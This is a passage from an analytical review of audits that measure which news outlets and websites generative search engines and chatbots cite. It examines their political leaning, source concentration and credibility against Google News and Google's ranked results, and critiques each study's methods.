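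The results also depend heavily on what counts as the centre. Yang's wide cutoffs make *The New York Times*, CNN and *The Guardian* all centrist. Media critics on the American right would be unlikely to accept that, and a cutoff at zero would classify CNN as left-leaning. But the wide centre may hide leanings in both directions. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of how the press covers AI, sorts American outlets into five classes. It classifies *The New York Times* as "Left-Center" and *Forbes* as "Right-Center", while Yang puts both in the centre. *Forbes* tied with Al Jazeera as Google's second most cited outlet.

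Researchers can also describe the same scores differently. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) applied DomainDemo scores to the sources that OpenAI's search models cited when checking political claims. The scores peaked at −0.3, the score of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The researchers saw a tendency to cite left-leaning sources, which they considered consistent with Yang's results. Under Yang's cutoffs, however, PolitiFact would be in the centre. Both studies found that the citations sit to the left of zero, but they use "left-leaning" differently.

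Another difficulty is that the scores are based on what American Twitter users share, while the questions came from all over the world. The left-leaning outlets among each provider's 20 most cited include *El País*, *Le Monde*, Al Jazeera, *The Hindu*, the Russian business site RBC and the Chinese portal Sina. In all three lists, most citations of left-leaning outlets went to outlets based outside the United States. It may be reasonable to call *Le Monde* left-leaning, but American Democrats sharing Sina more than Republicans do is very weak evidence of Sina's politics. Part of the "liberal bias" is therefore probably foreign news, although these lists contain less than half of each provider's left-leaning citations and the rest could look different.

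### The missing baseline

Earlier audits found that Google's results lean mildly to the left of zero, and a generative engine that passed them on unchanged would show the same lean. Yang did not run the users' questions through a traditional search engine, so the paper cannot establish whether generative search increased the lean, reduced it or left it the same.

Browsing data provide a baseline for the amount of news, but not for its politics. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the online activity of 900 American adults in March 2025, the month in which Yang's data begin. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. News websites were linked in 5% of these summaries and 5% of standard search results. Government sites were more common in the summaries, at 6% compared with 2%. At least for Google's summaries, then, a small share for news does not seem to be unique to generative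 search.

The lean can point the other way in a different country and against a different baseline. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined an Icelandic service, using a national survey to identify which outlets people on the left and right rely on. Of the 153 references it could match to a surveyed outlet, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, and the cited sources as a whole were to the right of the population. The service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in 287 answers. The result covers only one service and nine cited outlets, so it is weak evidence about generative engines in general, but it counts against the idea that they lean left wherever people use them.

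### What the regression can and cannot settle

Providers might differ in their citations because they received different questions. To account for this, Yang used regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding the others constant. Yang ran four regressions, one each for the percentage of an answer's news citations that went to left-leaning, right-leaning, high-quality and low-quality outlets. The data were 9,098 answers to English questions, each with at least one news citation. The factors included the provider, the user's country, the length of the question and the answer, the number of citations, the topic, the type of request (such as looking up a fact or asking for advice), and numerical summaries of each question's meaning.

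In a regression that held these factors constant, Google's left-leaning share was 4.0 percentage points higher than Perplexity's, and OpenAI's was 2.8 points lower. So the providers differ even when they answer similar questions.

Two of Yang's other conclusions are harder to accept. One is that the intercepts, 18.5% for left-leaning news and 2.5% for right-leaning news, are baseline percentages that confirm the lean. An intercept is the statistical model's prediction when all the other variables are zero, including the number of citations. Every answer in the sample has at least one citation, so the intercepts do not describe any real answer. The plain shares in the table above are a better guide to the lean.

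Yang also concludes that the citation patterns come mainly from the AI systems rather than from users' questions, partly because the "news updates" topic had no significant effect on the left-leaning share. But requests for practical guidance had a left-leaning share 6.5 points lower than requests for recommendations, a larger difference than either gap between providers. The difference by country was larger still. The share was about ten points higher for users in Russia and Mexico than for users in the United States, perhaps because the answers they received drew on more foreign outlets. All the factors in the regression together explained only 12% of the variation in the left-leaning share and 6% in the right-leaning share.

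One missing factor is the user's politics, which Yang had no record of, so the regression cannot show whether conservatives on the site received different sources from liberals. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents chose citations from a supplied pool of articles. When the user claimed to be a Republican or to distrust the media, the citations shifted to the right. If few of the site's users were conservative, or few revealed it, that would lower the right-leaning share of citations even if the models had no fixed preference.

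The data also don't include how many articles outlets published on each subject. If right-leaning outlets published little about graphics cards or diabetes, a politically neutral engine would rarely cite them on those subjects. Yang acknowledges that this kind of observational study cannot identify the cause.

Among news citations with a quality rating, 96.2% of OpenAI's, 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's went to high-quality outlets. Google's most cited outlet, indiatimes.com, is rated low-quality and probably accounts for more than half of Google's low-quality citations. The low-quality share was also 9.8 points higher for users in India than for those in the United States. Google's score may therefore be lower than OpenAI's more because of one large Indian publisher than because of a general tendency to cite low-quality outlets.

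### Whether users care which outlets an engine cites

If users disliked a one-sided list of sources, they might vote against answers that had one, which would give companies a reason to change their systems. Yang tested whether users vote this way, using 1,534 conversations in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner.

The test used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to analyse contests between pairs. It scores each answer by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and the further an answer's score is above its rival's, the more likely it is to win. Researchers find the weights that best fit the actual votes. If users favoured left-leaning sources, for example, the weight on the proportion of left-leaning citations would be positive. Miroyan and colleagues found a weight of 0.334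 for length in the full set of votes, which means that an answer one standard deviation (a typical difference in length) longer than its rival would win about 58% of the time if the two were otherwise equal.

In Yang's test, only the length of the answer had a significant effect. The political leaning and quality of the cited outlets did not, nor did the proportion of news among the citations.

This null result is less informative than it looks. In the full set of votes, users preferred answers with more citations, but this effect was also not significant in Yang's smaller sample, so that sample might well be too small to detect a weaker preference. There were also so few right-leaning citations that users had almost no chance to vote for or against them. Finally, the model estimates one weight for all users, so if liberals preferred left-leaning outlets and conservatives avoided them, the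 two effects could cancel out.

Other evidence does suggest that many users pay little attention to what a citation contains. Miroyan and colleagues checked whether cited pages supported the accompanying claims in about 800 conversations. Users favoured answers with more supporting citations (a weight of 0.29), but they favoured irrelevant citations almost as much (0.27). Votes also varied with the type of source. Answers citing technology sites, community platforms and social media tended to get more votes, and those citing Wikipedia fewer, perhaps because its long articles are poorly suited to questions about recent events. These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim that the citations caused the votes.

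In an experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults search answers with or without reference links. The answers covered nine subjects, including gun control, immigration and taxes on the wealthy, and participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each one was. Links increased trust, and invalid links (broken or invented) increased it as much as valid ones. The experiment did not vary which outlets the links pointed to, so it can't show whether Democrats would trust a link to Fox News less than a link to CNN.

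Only 1% of users clicked on a link in Google's AI summaries, according to Pew data reported in Search Engine Journal's *Pew Research Confirms Google AI Overviews Is Eroding Web Ecosystem*. Readers can notice an outlet's name without clicking, but with so few opening the links, user feedback seems unlikely to put much pressure on companies to balance their sources.

### Later logs of real conversations

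Yang's figures cover only models from spring 2025. By December 2025, LMArena's *Search Arena* had collected 109,629 votes and also covered models from xAI and Anthropic. Two later collections of conversations include these companies' products, but neither includes ratings of the outlets' politics.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users had made public through share links. xAI's Grok cited X, the social network it is integrated into, 40,624 times, more than three times as often as Wikipedia. Most of its other leading sources were established news outlets such as *The New York Times*, *Forbes* and *The Guardian*. Perplexity's leading sources were Wikipedia, Reddit and the US National Institutes of Health. Users chose which product to use and which conversations to share, so some of the difference may reflect who uses Grok and what for. But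 Grok's heavy use of X suggests that a count limited to news outlets would miss much of the political content in its sources.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. The ten most common domains supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's search results and 32.3% of Grok's, so some concentration exists before the model chooses what to cite.

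These records also list pages that the model found but did not cite, which Yang's data do not clearly separate from cited ones. ChatGPT received an average of 43 results per question when it searched, and it cited about 13% of the pages it found. This supports Strauss and colleagues' suspicion that OpenAI had trimmed its earlier logs. The cited pages came from more popular websites than the search results as a whole, so the model's selection probably adds to the advantage large sites already have in retrieval. Amani and colleagues did not test whether this selection also shifts citations to the left or right, but records of this kind would make such a test possible.

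## News requests put to chatbots and to Google News

Yang's study lacked a baseline from a traditional search engine. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, asked three chatbots and Google News for articles on the same topics on the same evenings. Two of the chatbots' selections of outlets leaned further right than Google News's. This result is compatible with the "pronounced liberal bias" Yang reported, because a chatbot can be to the right of Google News and still list far more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones.

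### Ten articles a day on 24 topics

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search. Every evening from 15 to 21 May 2025, a program told each model that it was a personal assistant to a news reader and asked for the ten latest online articles in English about each topic. The topics included the Gaza war, American tariffs, the Polish presidential election, abortion policy, gun control and sea-level rise. About half the topics came from a list of controversial issues on the website ProCon.org. To keep the wording neutral, the researchers named each topic by the title of its Wikipedia article. They set the location to the United States and used the top ten Google News results as the baseline.

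The models returned only titles and links. Strictly speaking, the links are recommendations rather than citations, since there was no written answer for them to support.

If every list had been full, each system would have returned 1,680 links over the week.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links returned | 1,657 | 1,252 | 860 | 1,677 |
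| Different domains | 127 | 157 | 117 | 291 |
| Average outlets per topic | 11.1 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 19.8 |
| Gini index, all topics together | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

A person who asked GPT-4o-mini about one topic every day for a week would have received about 69 links from only 11 outlets, or six links per outlet. Google News would have given about 70 links from 20 outlets. The gap in the number of outlets was statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Claude but not for Gemini (p = 0.093, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time). Gemini also returned only about five links per request instead of ten, which limited how many outlets it could cite, but adjusting for the number of links did not change the results.

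The evidence on concentration is weaker. Minici and colleagues compared the Gini index topic by topic, and only GPT-4o-mini was significantly less even than Google News, so their summary that the models "allocate attention more unevenly" holds for only one of the three models. Claude's overall index matches Google News's to two decimal places, even though Claude listed about half as many domains. This is possible because the index ignores outlets that a system never lists.

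A revised version of the paper, from May 2026, kept the main results and added a test of whether the lists are stable. The researchers put ten topics to GPT-4o-mini ten times each and measured the overlap between the sets of links, which is the number of links in both sets divided by the number in either. The median was 0.8, about what two lists of ten links would score if they shared nine (9/11, or 0.82). GPT-4o-mini's small set of outlets was therefore not due to chance in a single run. The researchers did not run this test on the other two models.

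### Outlets that rose and fell

Minici and colleagues also compared each outlet's prominence in the chatbots' lists and in Google News. *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* were less prominent in the chatbots' lists. Wikipedia was more prominent there, since it never appeared in Google News, probably because Google filters it out.

Claude's lists gave more prominence to official and civil-society sites, such as the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (the American public health agency), the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. Claude had the lowest share of news sites of the four systems, while GPT-4o-mini had a higher share than Google News itself. After reading examples, three of the researchers thought Claude was using primary sources to rely less on the media. Another possible explanation is that Claude's search tool had access to fewer newspapers.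 The prompt had asked for news articles, and a White House statement on tariffs is not independent reporting.

Gemini's mix of source types was the closest to Google News's, perhaps because Google runs both. But Gemini gave more prominence than Google News did to Anadolu Agency, a Turkish state-run news agency that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as "mixed" for factual reporting, and less to *New Scientist* and Britannica.

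The revised paper also tests whether commercial partnerships matter, using 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships. GPT-4o-mini ranked these outlets higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its links. Because the comparison uses the same outlets throughout, the difference can't be explained by partners being big publishers that any engine would rank highly. The contracts still may not have caused it, since OpenAI may have signed deals with outlets its systems already used heavily. A partnership also does not guarantee prominence. *The Guardian* fell in the chatbots' lists although its owner had announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025.

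### What "to the right of Google News" means

Minici and colleagues rated outlets' political lean using Media Bias/Fact Check's seven classes, numbered from −3 on the extreme left to +3 on the extreme right. About 84% of the links went to a rated outlet. The researchers then compared each chatbot's average score with Google News's, adjusting for topic and for each link's position in the list. GPT-4o-mini and Claude were significantly to the right of Google News. Gemini was slightly to the left, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.03).

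The difference in averages does not establish the paper's claim that GPT-4o-mini and Claude list relatively more right-leaning outlets, because an average can move to the right without any more right-leaning links. The invented lists below, of ten links each, show how.

| | Left-centre (−1) | Least biased (0) | Right-centre (+1) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 6 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
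| Chatbot | 4 | 5 | 1 | −0.3 |

The chatbot is to the right of Google News, but it still lists four outlets on the left for every one on the right.

Something like this probably happened with GPT-4o-mini. *The New York Times*, which some raters class as left of centre, fell in its lists. In Yang's data, OpenAI's models cited mostly centrist outlets, and the two they cited most were news agencies. Replacing a *New York Times* article with a news agency report moves the average to the right. The order of the companies covered by both audits is also the same. Yang found the smallest left-leaning share in OpenAI's models and the largest in Google's.

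Yang's data did not include Claude, and the reason for its shift is less clear. The sites that rose in its lists include those of both the White House, then under a Republican president, and the American Civil Liberties Union, a liberal advocacy group.

The significance of these results may also be somewhat overstated. The analysis allows for differences between topics but treats multiple links to the same outlet as separate observations. GPT-4o-mini's 1,657 links went to only 127 domains and were spread very unevenly among them, so the ratings of a few outlets largely determine its average.

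### Two measures of reliability

Media Bias/Fact Check also rates how factual an outlet's reporting is. GPT-4o-mini's outlets were rated substantially more factual than Google News's, while Gemini's did not differ significantly from Google News's. Claude's were rated slightly less factual, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

Minici and colleagues repeated the comparison with Wikipedia's Perennial Sources List, where editors collectively rate sources from "generally reliable" to "deprecated". This time, all three chatbots' outlets were rated more reliable than Google News's. The researchers treat the second test as support for the first. That is fair for GPT-4o-mini, but for Claude the two tests gave opposite results.

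The results may conflict because the two rating lists cover different shares of the links. Wikipedia's list rates the sources of only about 56% of them, compared with 86% for Media Bias/Fact Check. The unrated links probably include many of the smaller outlets that made Google News's results more varied, so the two tests may cover rather different sets of outlets. GPT-4o-mini probably listed more reliable outlets than Google News, but whether Claude did is still an open question.

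### Sixteen kinds of reader

Minici and colleagues reran the audit with 16 reader profiles to check whether chatbots choose outlets to suit the user, which would make results for an anonymous reader a poor guide to what real people see. The profiles covered every combination of rich or poor, male or female, young or old, and left-wing or right-wing. The researchers put each profile in the model's instructions, describing the user as, for example, a poor, young, left-wing woman. The results did not change significantly for any profile, or for all the right-wing profiles pooled together.

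This is surprising given the experiment in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, in which AI agents cited more right-leaning sources when the user claimed to be a Republican. The difference may be that those agents chose from a pool of articles the researchers supplied, whereas the chatbots here had to search for their own. If a chatbot searches for "gun control policy" whoever the reader is, it will get much the same articles each time and have little chance to tailor its list. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models. The profiles were also only a few words long, and a long history of conversations with one user might have a larger effect.

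### GPT-4o with a separate news feed

*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, a much larger comparison by Jaidka and Furniturewala, also found GPT less left-leaning than Google News but reached a different result on quality. The researchers used more than 80,000 political queries covering 11 countries. Each query was about a party's policies and achievements on one issue in one region, ahead of a 2024 election. Where a country or region had a dominant language other than English, they also asked in that language.

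They followed a procedure that OpenAI had published for developers instead of testing ChatGPT's own search, which outside programs could not use at the time. GPT-4o wrote five variations of each query, and NewsAPI, a service that lets programs search for news articles, returned results for all six versions. GPT-4o then wrote a hypothetical answer, with placeholders instead of facts, and a program ranked the articles by their similarity to it. GPT-4o wrote the final answer from the top ten articles.

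An earlier version of the study, *The News with ChatGPT*, reports "slightly lower partisanship scores" for GPT-4o than for Google News. For queries about the Democratic and Republican parties, both systems returned mainly left-leaning outlets, and Google News leaned further left on most groups of issues. GPT-4o's results were centrist on water and sanitation and on personal safety.

*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* also reports that GPT-4o retrieved less relevant and more controversial content than Google News. A shortage of relevant news probably explains some of the irrelevant results, because the two systems tended to do badly on the same queries. Both returned less relevant articles for low-income countries, and neither found much for Panama or Singapore.

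To check whether NewsAPI was a fair substitute for ChatGPT's search, Jaidka and Furniturewala typed about 80 American queries into ChatGPT by hand. They also ran the same queries through their own system with Bing in place of NewsAPI. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Source of the articles | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | No rating | Left share of rated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
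| ChatGPT's own interface | 55% | 6% | 39% | 90% |
| GPT-4o with NewsAPI | 72% | 22% | 6% | 77% |
| GPT-4o with Bing | 35% | 57% | 8% | 38% |

Changing the feed from NewsAPI to Bing while keeping the same language model shifted the articles from strongly left-leaning to mostly right-leaning. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only about 80 queries, but a swing this large is good evidence that the pages available to a model can affect political lean more than the model does.

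The check also casts doubt on whether the main result applies to ChatGPT itself. Jaidka and Furniturewala consider NewsAPI a reasonable approximation that, if anything, returns somewhat more left-leaning articles than ChatGPT. This is true as a share of all articles, but 39% of the articles from ChatGPT's interface had no rating. Among rated articles, ChatGPT's were further to the left than NewsAPI's. The finding that GPT-4o leaned less than Google News may therefore reflect NewsAPI's articles more than ChatGPT's.

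In the same check, 88% of the articles from NewsAPI and 87% of those from ChatGPT came from credible sources, so the choice of feed does not obviously explain why the two studies disagree about quality. The mix of countries and languages is a more likely cause, since Minici and colleagues asked only in English with the location set to the United States. The two teams also used different models and kinds of questions.

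Jaidka and Furniturewala then tested whether the source of the news affects what people learn, in an experiment with 922 participants in the United States and India. Participants either read a list of articles or discussed the news with a chatbot, and the articles came from either the GPT-4o system or Google News. Chatbot users gained more knowledge than list readers, whichever source supplied the articles. Those whose chatbot used the GPT-4o articles also became worse at recognising misinformation. The estimated effect for the Google News chatbot was smaller and not significant, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the choice of articles made the difference.

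### Google News as the baseline

Both studies measure political lean against Google News, and earlier audits found Google's news results slightly left of zero. A different baseline could reverse the direction of the lean they report. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) compared Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo and found that Google returned the most politically neutral sources, while the other two were more likely to return right-leaning ones. GPT-4o-mini's lists might therefore have leaned left relative to Bing's results.

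Google News has some advantages as a baseline. The same study found that its results were less likely to reflect the ideology of the query, so small differences in wording should matter less. People asking chatbots for the latest news might also have used Google News otherwise. But it is a news product, while the chatbots searched the open web, so some differences were almost inevitable, such as the absence of Wikipedia from Google News. Minici and colleagues acknowledge that including Google's ordinary search results would make the comparison more complete, and other researchers have since compared chatbots' citations with those results.

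### Other prompts, interfaces and models

People seldom ask a chatbot for ten recent articles. Minici and colleagues estimate that requests for news made up between 1.3% and 5% of English prompts in three public collections of conversations. Even users who want news may ask a question such as what is happening in Gaza, and a model may choose different pages when it writes an answer than when it is told to list articles.

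The three models also ran through the programming interface, where the cited outlets can differ greatly from those on the website most people use. For *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, researchers in Hamburg collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries. According to The Decoder, two conservative outlets, *Welt* and *Bild*, received about 13% of the references on ChatGPT's website but only 2% through the programming interface, where Wikipedia received almost 15%. An audit of one version could therefore misjudge the other's political leaning, although in this case the average leaning of the cited outlets was close to that of the German population.

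In the same study, asking for a broad mix of sources increased the number of sites by a factor of 1.9 on the website and 1.4 through the programming interface. It also brought in unreliable sites, including one with reported ties to the Russian government. The 16 profiles varied who was asking, whereas the German researchers varied the request itself, so the profile results do not show that prompts are unimportant.

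Results in English may not carry over to other languages either, as the Swedish answers from Copilot that Karlstad University described suggest.

IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*, a British think tank's analysis of newer systems, found that ChatGPT used *The Guardian* as a source in 58% of its answers to news queries, far more often than any other outlet. *The Guardian*'s fall in the 2025 audit therefore does not apply to chatbots in general, and may depend on the country or the version of the model. The concentration of citations in a few outlets seems more persistent. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reported from the same research that an average of 34% of each tool's journalistic citations went to a single news brand.

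Chatbots from different companies also still differ widely in how often they cite the same outlet. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* analysed 12,600 answers from six chatbots to questions about recent news. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, the two Gemini models in 4.1% and 6.9%, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none.

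## Cited pages compared with Google's ranked results

Several research teams have compared the pages that generative search engines cite with Google's ordinary search results rather than with Google News. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* calls low overlap between systems a consistent finding of audits, and the comparisons with Google also found low overlap. Generative engines cite many sites that Google does not rank highly for the same query, although Google's own AI Overviews stay closer to its results than OpenAI's models do. Only one of the comparisons below measured whether the cited sites lean further left or right than Google's results.

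### Ways to measure overlap

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared the pages that AI Overviews cited on medical questions with Google's top five results for the same questions. Google returned 14,443 pages, the overviews cited 23,657, and 6,412 were in both sets. The shared pages made up 44% of Google's results, 27% of the pages the overviews cited, and 20% of all pages in either set, so a figure such as "44% overlap" is ambiguous unless the total is specified.

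| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Google's results that the overviews also cited | 6,412 / 14,443 | 44.4% |
| Share of the overviews' citations that were in Google's top five | 6,412 / 23,657 | 27.1% |
| Jaccard similarity | 6,412 / 31,688 | 20.2% |

Minici and colleagues used Jaccard similarity (items in both sets divided by items in either) for repeated lists. This measure depends heavily on the length of the lists. If an engine cites four sites and all four are in Google's top ten, the similarity is only 0.4. A short list of citations will therefore look different from Google's results partly because it is short.

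Researchers can measure the overlap between cited pages and Google's results by page or by domain. If Google ranks one CNN article on tariffs and ChatGPT cites another, the two overlap by domain but not by page. Domain overlap is usually higher, and it better shows which outlets a reader sees.

Rank-biased overlap also takes order into account. It measures the overlap between the top result in each list, then the top two, the top three and so on, and averages these overlaps with more weight on the early ones. Two lists with the same pages in opposite order have a Jaccard similarity of 1 but a lower rank-biased overlap.

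Comparisons of credibility or political leaning can also depend on what share of domains have ratings and how far down Google's results page the researchers look.

### Six generative engines against Google and Bing

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The queries were terms trending in the United States in July and August 2025, related questions that Google suggested, and 2,281 controversial questions from Quora. The most common subjects were entertainment, society and sport.

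The generative engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the traditional engines returned 10.3 on their first page. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers and Gemini cited nothing in 38%. Of all the domains in the results, 37% appeared only in the generative engines, 38% in both kinds of engine, and 25% only in Google or Bing.

These percentages weight a site cited once the same as Wikipedia, and they compare six generative engines with only two search engines, Google and Bing. Copilot supplied almost half of the generative engines' citations, so it may account for many of the domains that neither Google nor Bing returned.

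The overlap for a single query better describes what one user would notice. On average, Perplexity cited 41% of the domains that Google returned for the same query, Copilot 18%, Gemini and ChatGPT 12% each, and Grok 5.5%. Sharing an owner with the search engine made little difference. Gemini overlapped with Google no more than ChatGPT did, and Copilot cited only 8% of the domains that Bing returned, although Microsoft runs both.

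Among news sites, ChatGPT gave more prominence to Reuters and the Associated Press than the traditional engines did, which fits Yang's finding that OpenAI's models cited these two outlets most. Google and Bing gave more prominence to CNN, *USA Today* and Townhall, a conservative opinion site. Switching to ChatGPT would therefore make outlets on both sides of American politics less prominent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that generative engines do not outperform traditional ones on credibility or political neutrality. Their credibility averages are weak evidence of whether the engines choose reliable news outlets. The averages rely on Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates only 9% to 29% of each engine's domains, and about a third of all the rated links go to Wikipedia, which scores −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10. Wikipedia received 41% of the rated citations from Gemini, which had the lowest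 credibility of the eight engines. Bing had the highest, but 28% of its rated links led to bing.com itself.

All eight engines had an average political score left of zero. Google and Bing did too, so the result is not evidence that generative search introduced the lean. Gemini stood out for how often it cited extreme sites, with 6.4% of its rated citations going to far-left sites.

Zhang and colleagues also call Grok the least neutral engine, because the sites it cited averaged a score of exactly zero in only 16% of its answers. This is an odd test of neutrality, since an answer citing outlets at −8 and +8 passes but one citing a single outlet at −0.5 fails. The researchers' explanation, that Grok and Gemini cite so few sites that each one matters more, is plausible for both.

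### Independent, company and social sites

Li and Sinnamon found that generative engines cited many company websites, but they did not compare these engines with a traditional one. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, makes that comparison for consumer products. The researchers wrote 100 query templates, such as "Rank the best {topic} from 1 to 10", and filled each with ten topics, including laptops, airlines and credit cards. They compared the domains each model cited for these 1,000 queries with the domains in Google's top ten results.

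The average Jaccard similarity was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. If both lists had ten domains, 15.2% would mean two or three shared domains, and 4.0% fewer than one. For more than half of the queries, GPT-4o and Google had no domain in common. The differences between models were statistically significant, but the test treated the 1,000 queries as independent even though they covered only ten topics. The results could be quite different for news or politics.

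To compare source types, Chen and colleagues used 300 separate queries about consumer electronics. GPT-4o sorted the cited sites into independent media (including review sites), company-owned sites and social sites, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Where the paper gives only two of a system's three shares, the third share in the table below is 100% minus the other two.

| | Independent media | Company-owned | Social |
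|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 41% | 26% | 34% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 34% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 46% | 8% |

All four models gave larger shares than Google to independent media and company sites, and a smaller share to social media, including forums such as Reddit. The shares depended heavily on the purpose of the query. Company sites received 52% to 68% of the models' citations when the user wanted to buy something, while independent media received 59% to 86% when the user was comparing products.

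An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), reports a similar result for independent media but a different one for companies. For American queries about software, independent media made up 72.7% of the sources in AI search and 45.4% in Google, while company sites made up 26.7% and 43.7%. So generative engines seem to favor independent media fairly consistently on consumer questions, but whether they cite companies more than Google does seems to depend on the product. Neither paper settles the matter for Li and Sinnamon's questions about public affairs.

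### Eleven thousand factual questions

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of questions that people had typed into Google, with 1,000 questions for each of 11 topics, such as history, sport, and politics and news. The study compared Google's links with Google's AI Overviews and with GPT-4o-mini using web search. A revised version added a Grok model that wrote answers using Perplexity's search.

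| | GPT-4o-mini | AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok | Google's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average citations or links per question | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Different domains | 7,606 | 14,279 | 22,562 | 26,891 |
| Encyclopedias and reference sites | 27.3% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| News | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Government and institutions | 7.0% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 13.4% |

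Huang and colleagues compared each system's 100 most cited domains with Google's. The Jaccard similarity was 25% for GPT-4o-mini, 38% for Perplexity and 68% for AI Overviews. Jaccard similarity is lower than the share of domains the two lists have in common, so 25% means that 40 of the 100 domains are on both lists, and 68% means that 81 are.

On the other hand, two systems can have similar lists of most-cited sites and still cite different sites for any given question. For instance, one may often cite Wikipedia for questions about history, while the other often cites it for questions about music.

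News makes up about four times as large a share of GPT-4o-mini's citations as of Google's links, but GPT-4o-mini cites far fewer pages. Multiplying the shares by the number of links gives about 23 news citations per 100 questions for GPT-4o-mini and 16 for Google. GPT-4o-mini differs more from Perplexity than from Google, so saying that generative search cites more news than Google would summarize these results poorly. The audit did not rate the outlets' politics.

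### AI Overviews against the links below them

AI Overviews allow the most direct comparison because they appear on the same page as Google's links. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending American queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them. On average, 48.0% of the domains an overview cited were among the first ten links, and 29.8% were not on the first page.

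Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, obtained nearly the same result from 4,706 queries on politics, science, products and other subjects. They found that 53% of the cited domains were outside Google's top ten and 27% were outside the top 100. About half of Xu and colleagues' queries were about sport, so the agreement between such different samples is good evidence that roughly half of the sites an overview cites come from outside the top ten.

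Google's AI Overviews and its ranked results overlap less by page than by domain. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.18 between the pages in the two lists, or fewer than three shared pages when each list has about nine. The similarity between the pages cited by Google's Gemini chatbot and by AI Overviews was even lower, at 0.11.

Cited sites from outside Google's first page can be as credible as those on it. Xu and colleagues rated domains with a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings. Cited sites missing from the first page averaged 0.757, slightly above the 0.724 for those that appeared on it.

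Whether overviews cite more credible sources than Google's results depends on how many of the results are counted. The overviews' sources averaged 0.732 for credibility, compared with 0.611 for the full first page, but that page held about 32 links, half of them to social media and similar platforms. The overviews scored slightly higher than the first ten links but slightly lower than the first three (0.736 compared with 0.753), so a user who would otherwise have opened one of the top links gains nothing in credibility from the overview's sources. The overviews' average varies because each comparison covers a different set of queries.

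For political figures, the difference was also small. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* asked what members of the US Congress and losing candidates were known for. Among rated sources, 11.4% of those in overviews had low or medium credibility, compared with 10.6% in Google's results and 15.0% in Gemini's. The overviews cited *The New York Times*, *Politico* and the Associated Press more often than Google's links did, and congress.gov less often. That could alter the sources' political leaning, which the study did not measure.

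The evidence on official sources is mixed. *Does the Citation Matter?* found that, compared with Google's top results, overviews on medical questions cited commercial health publishers more often and government health services and academic hospitals less often. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found a similar shift away from government and educational sites across its main set of queries. In Pew's browsing data, however, government sites appeared more often in overviews than in the ranked results. Pew recorded ordinary users' searches in March 2025, while researchers chose the queries for the other two studies. The difference may therefore come from the questions or from changes to the product.

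Citations can also exaggerate how much a source contributed. Huang and colleagues compared the text of answers with that of the cited pages. AI Overviews drew much less on the social media and forum pages they cited than on other cited pages, and more on Wikipedia. An overview that cites both Reddit and Wikipedia may therefore take most of its content from Wikipedia.

### Fewer sites per engine, more sites in total

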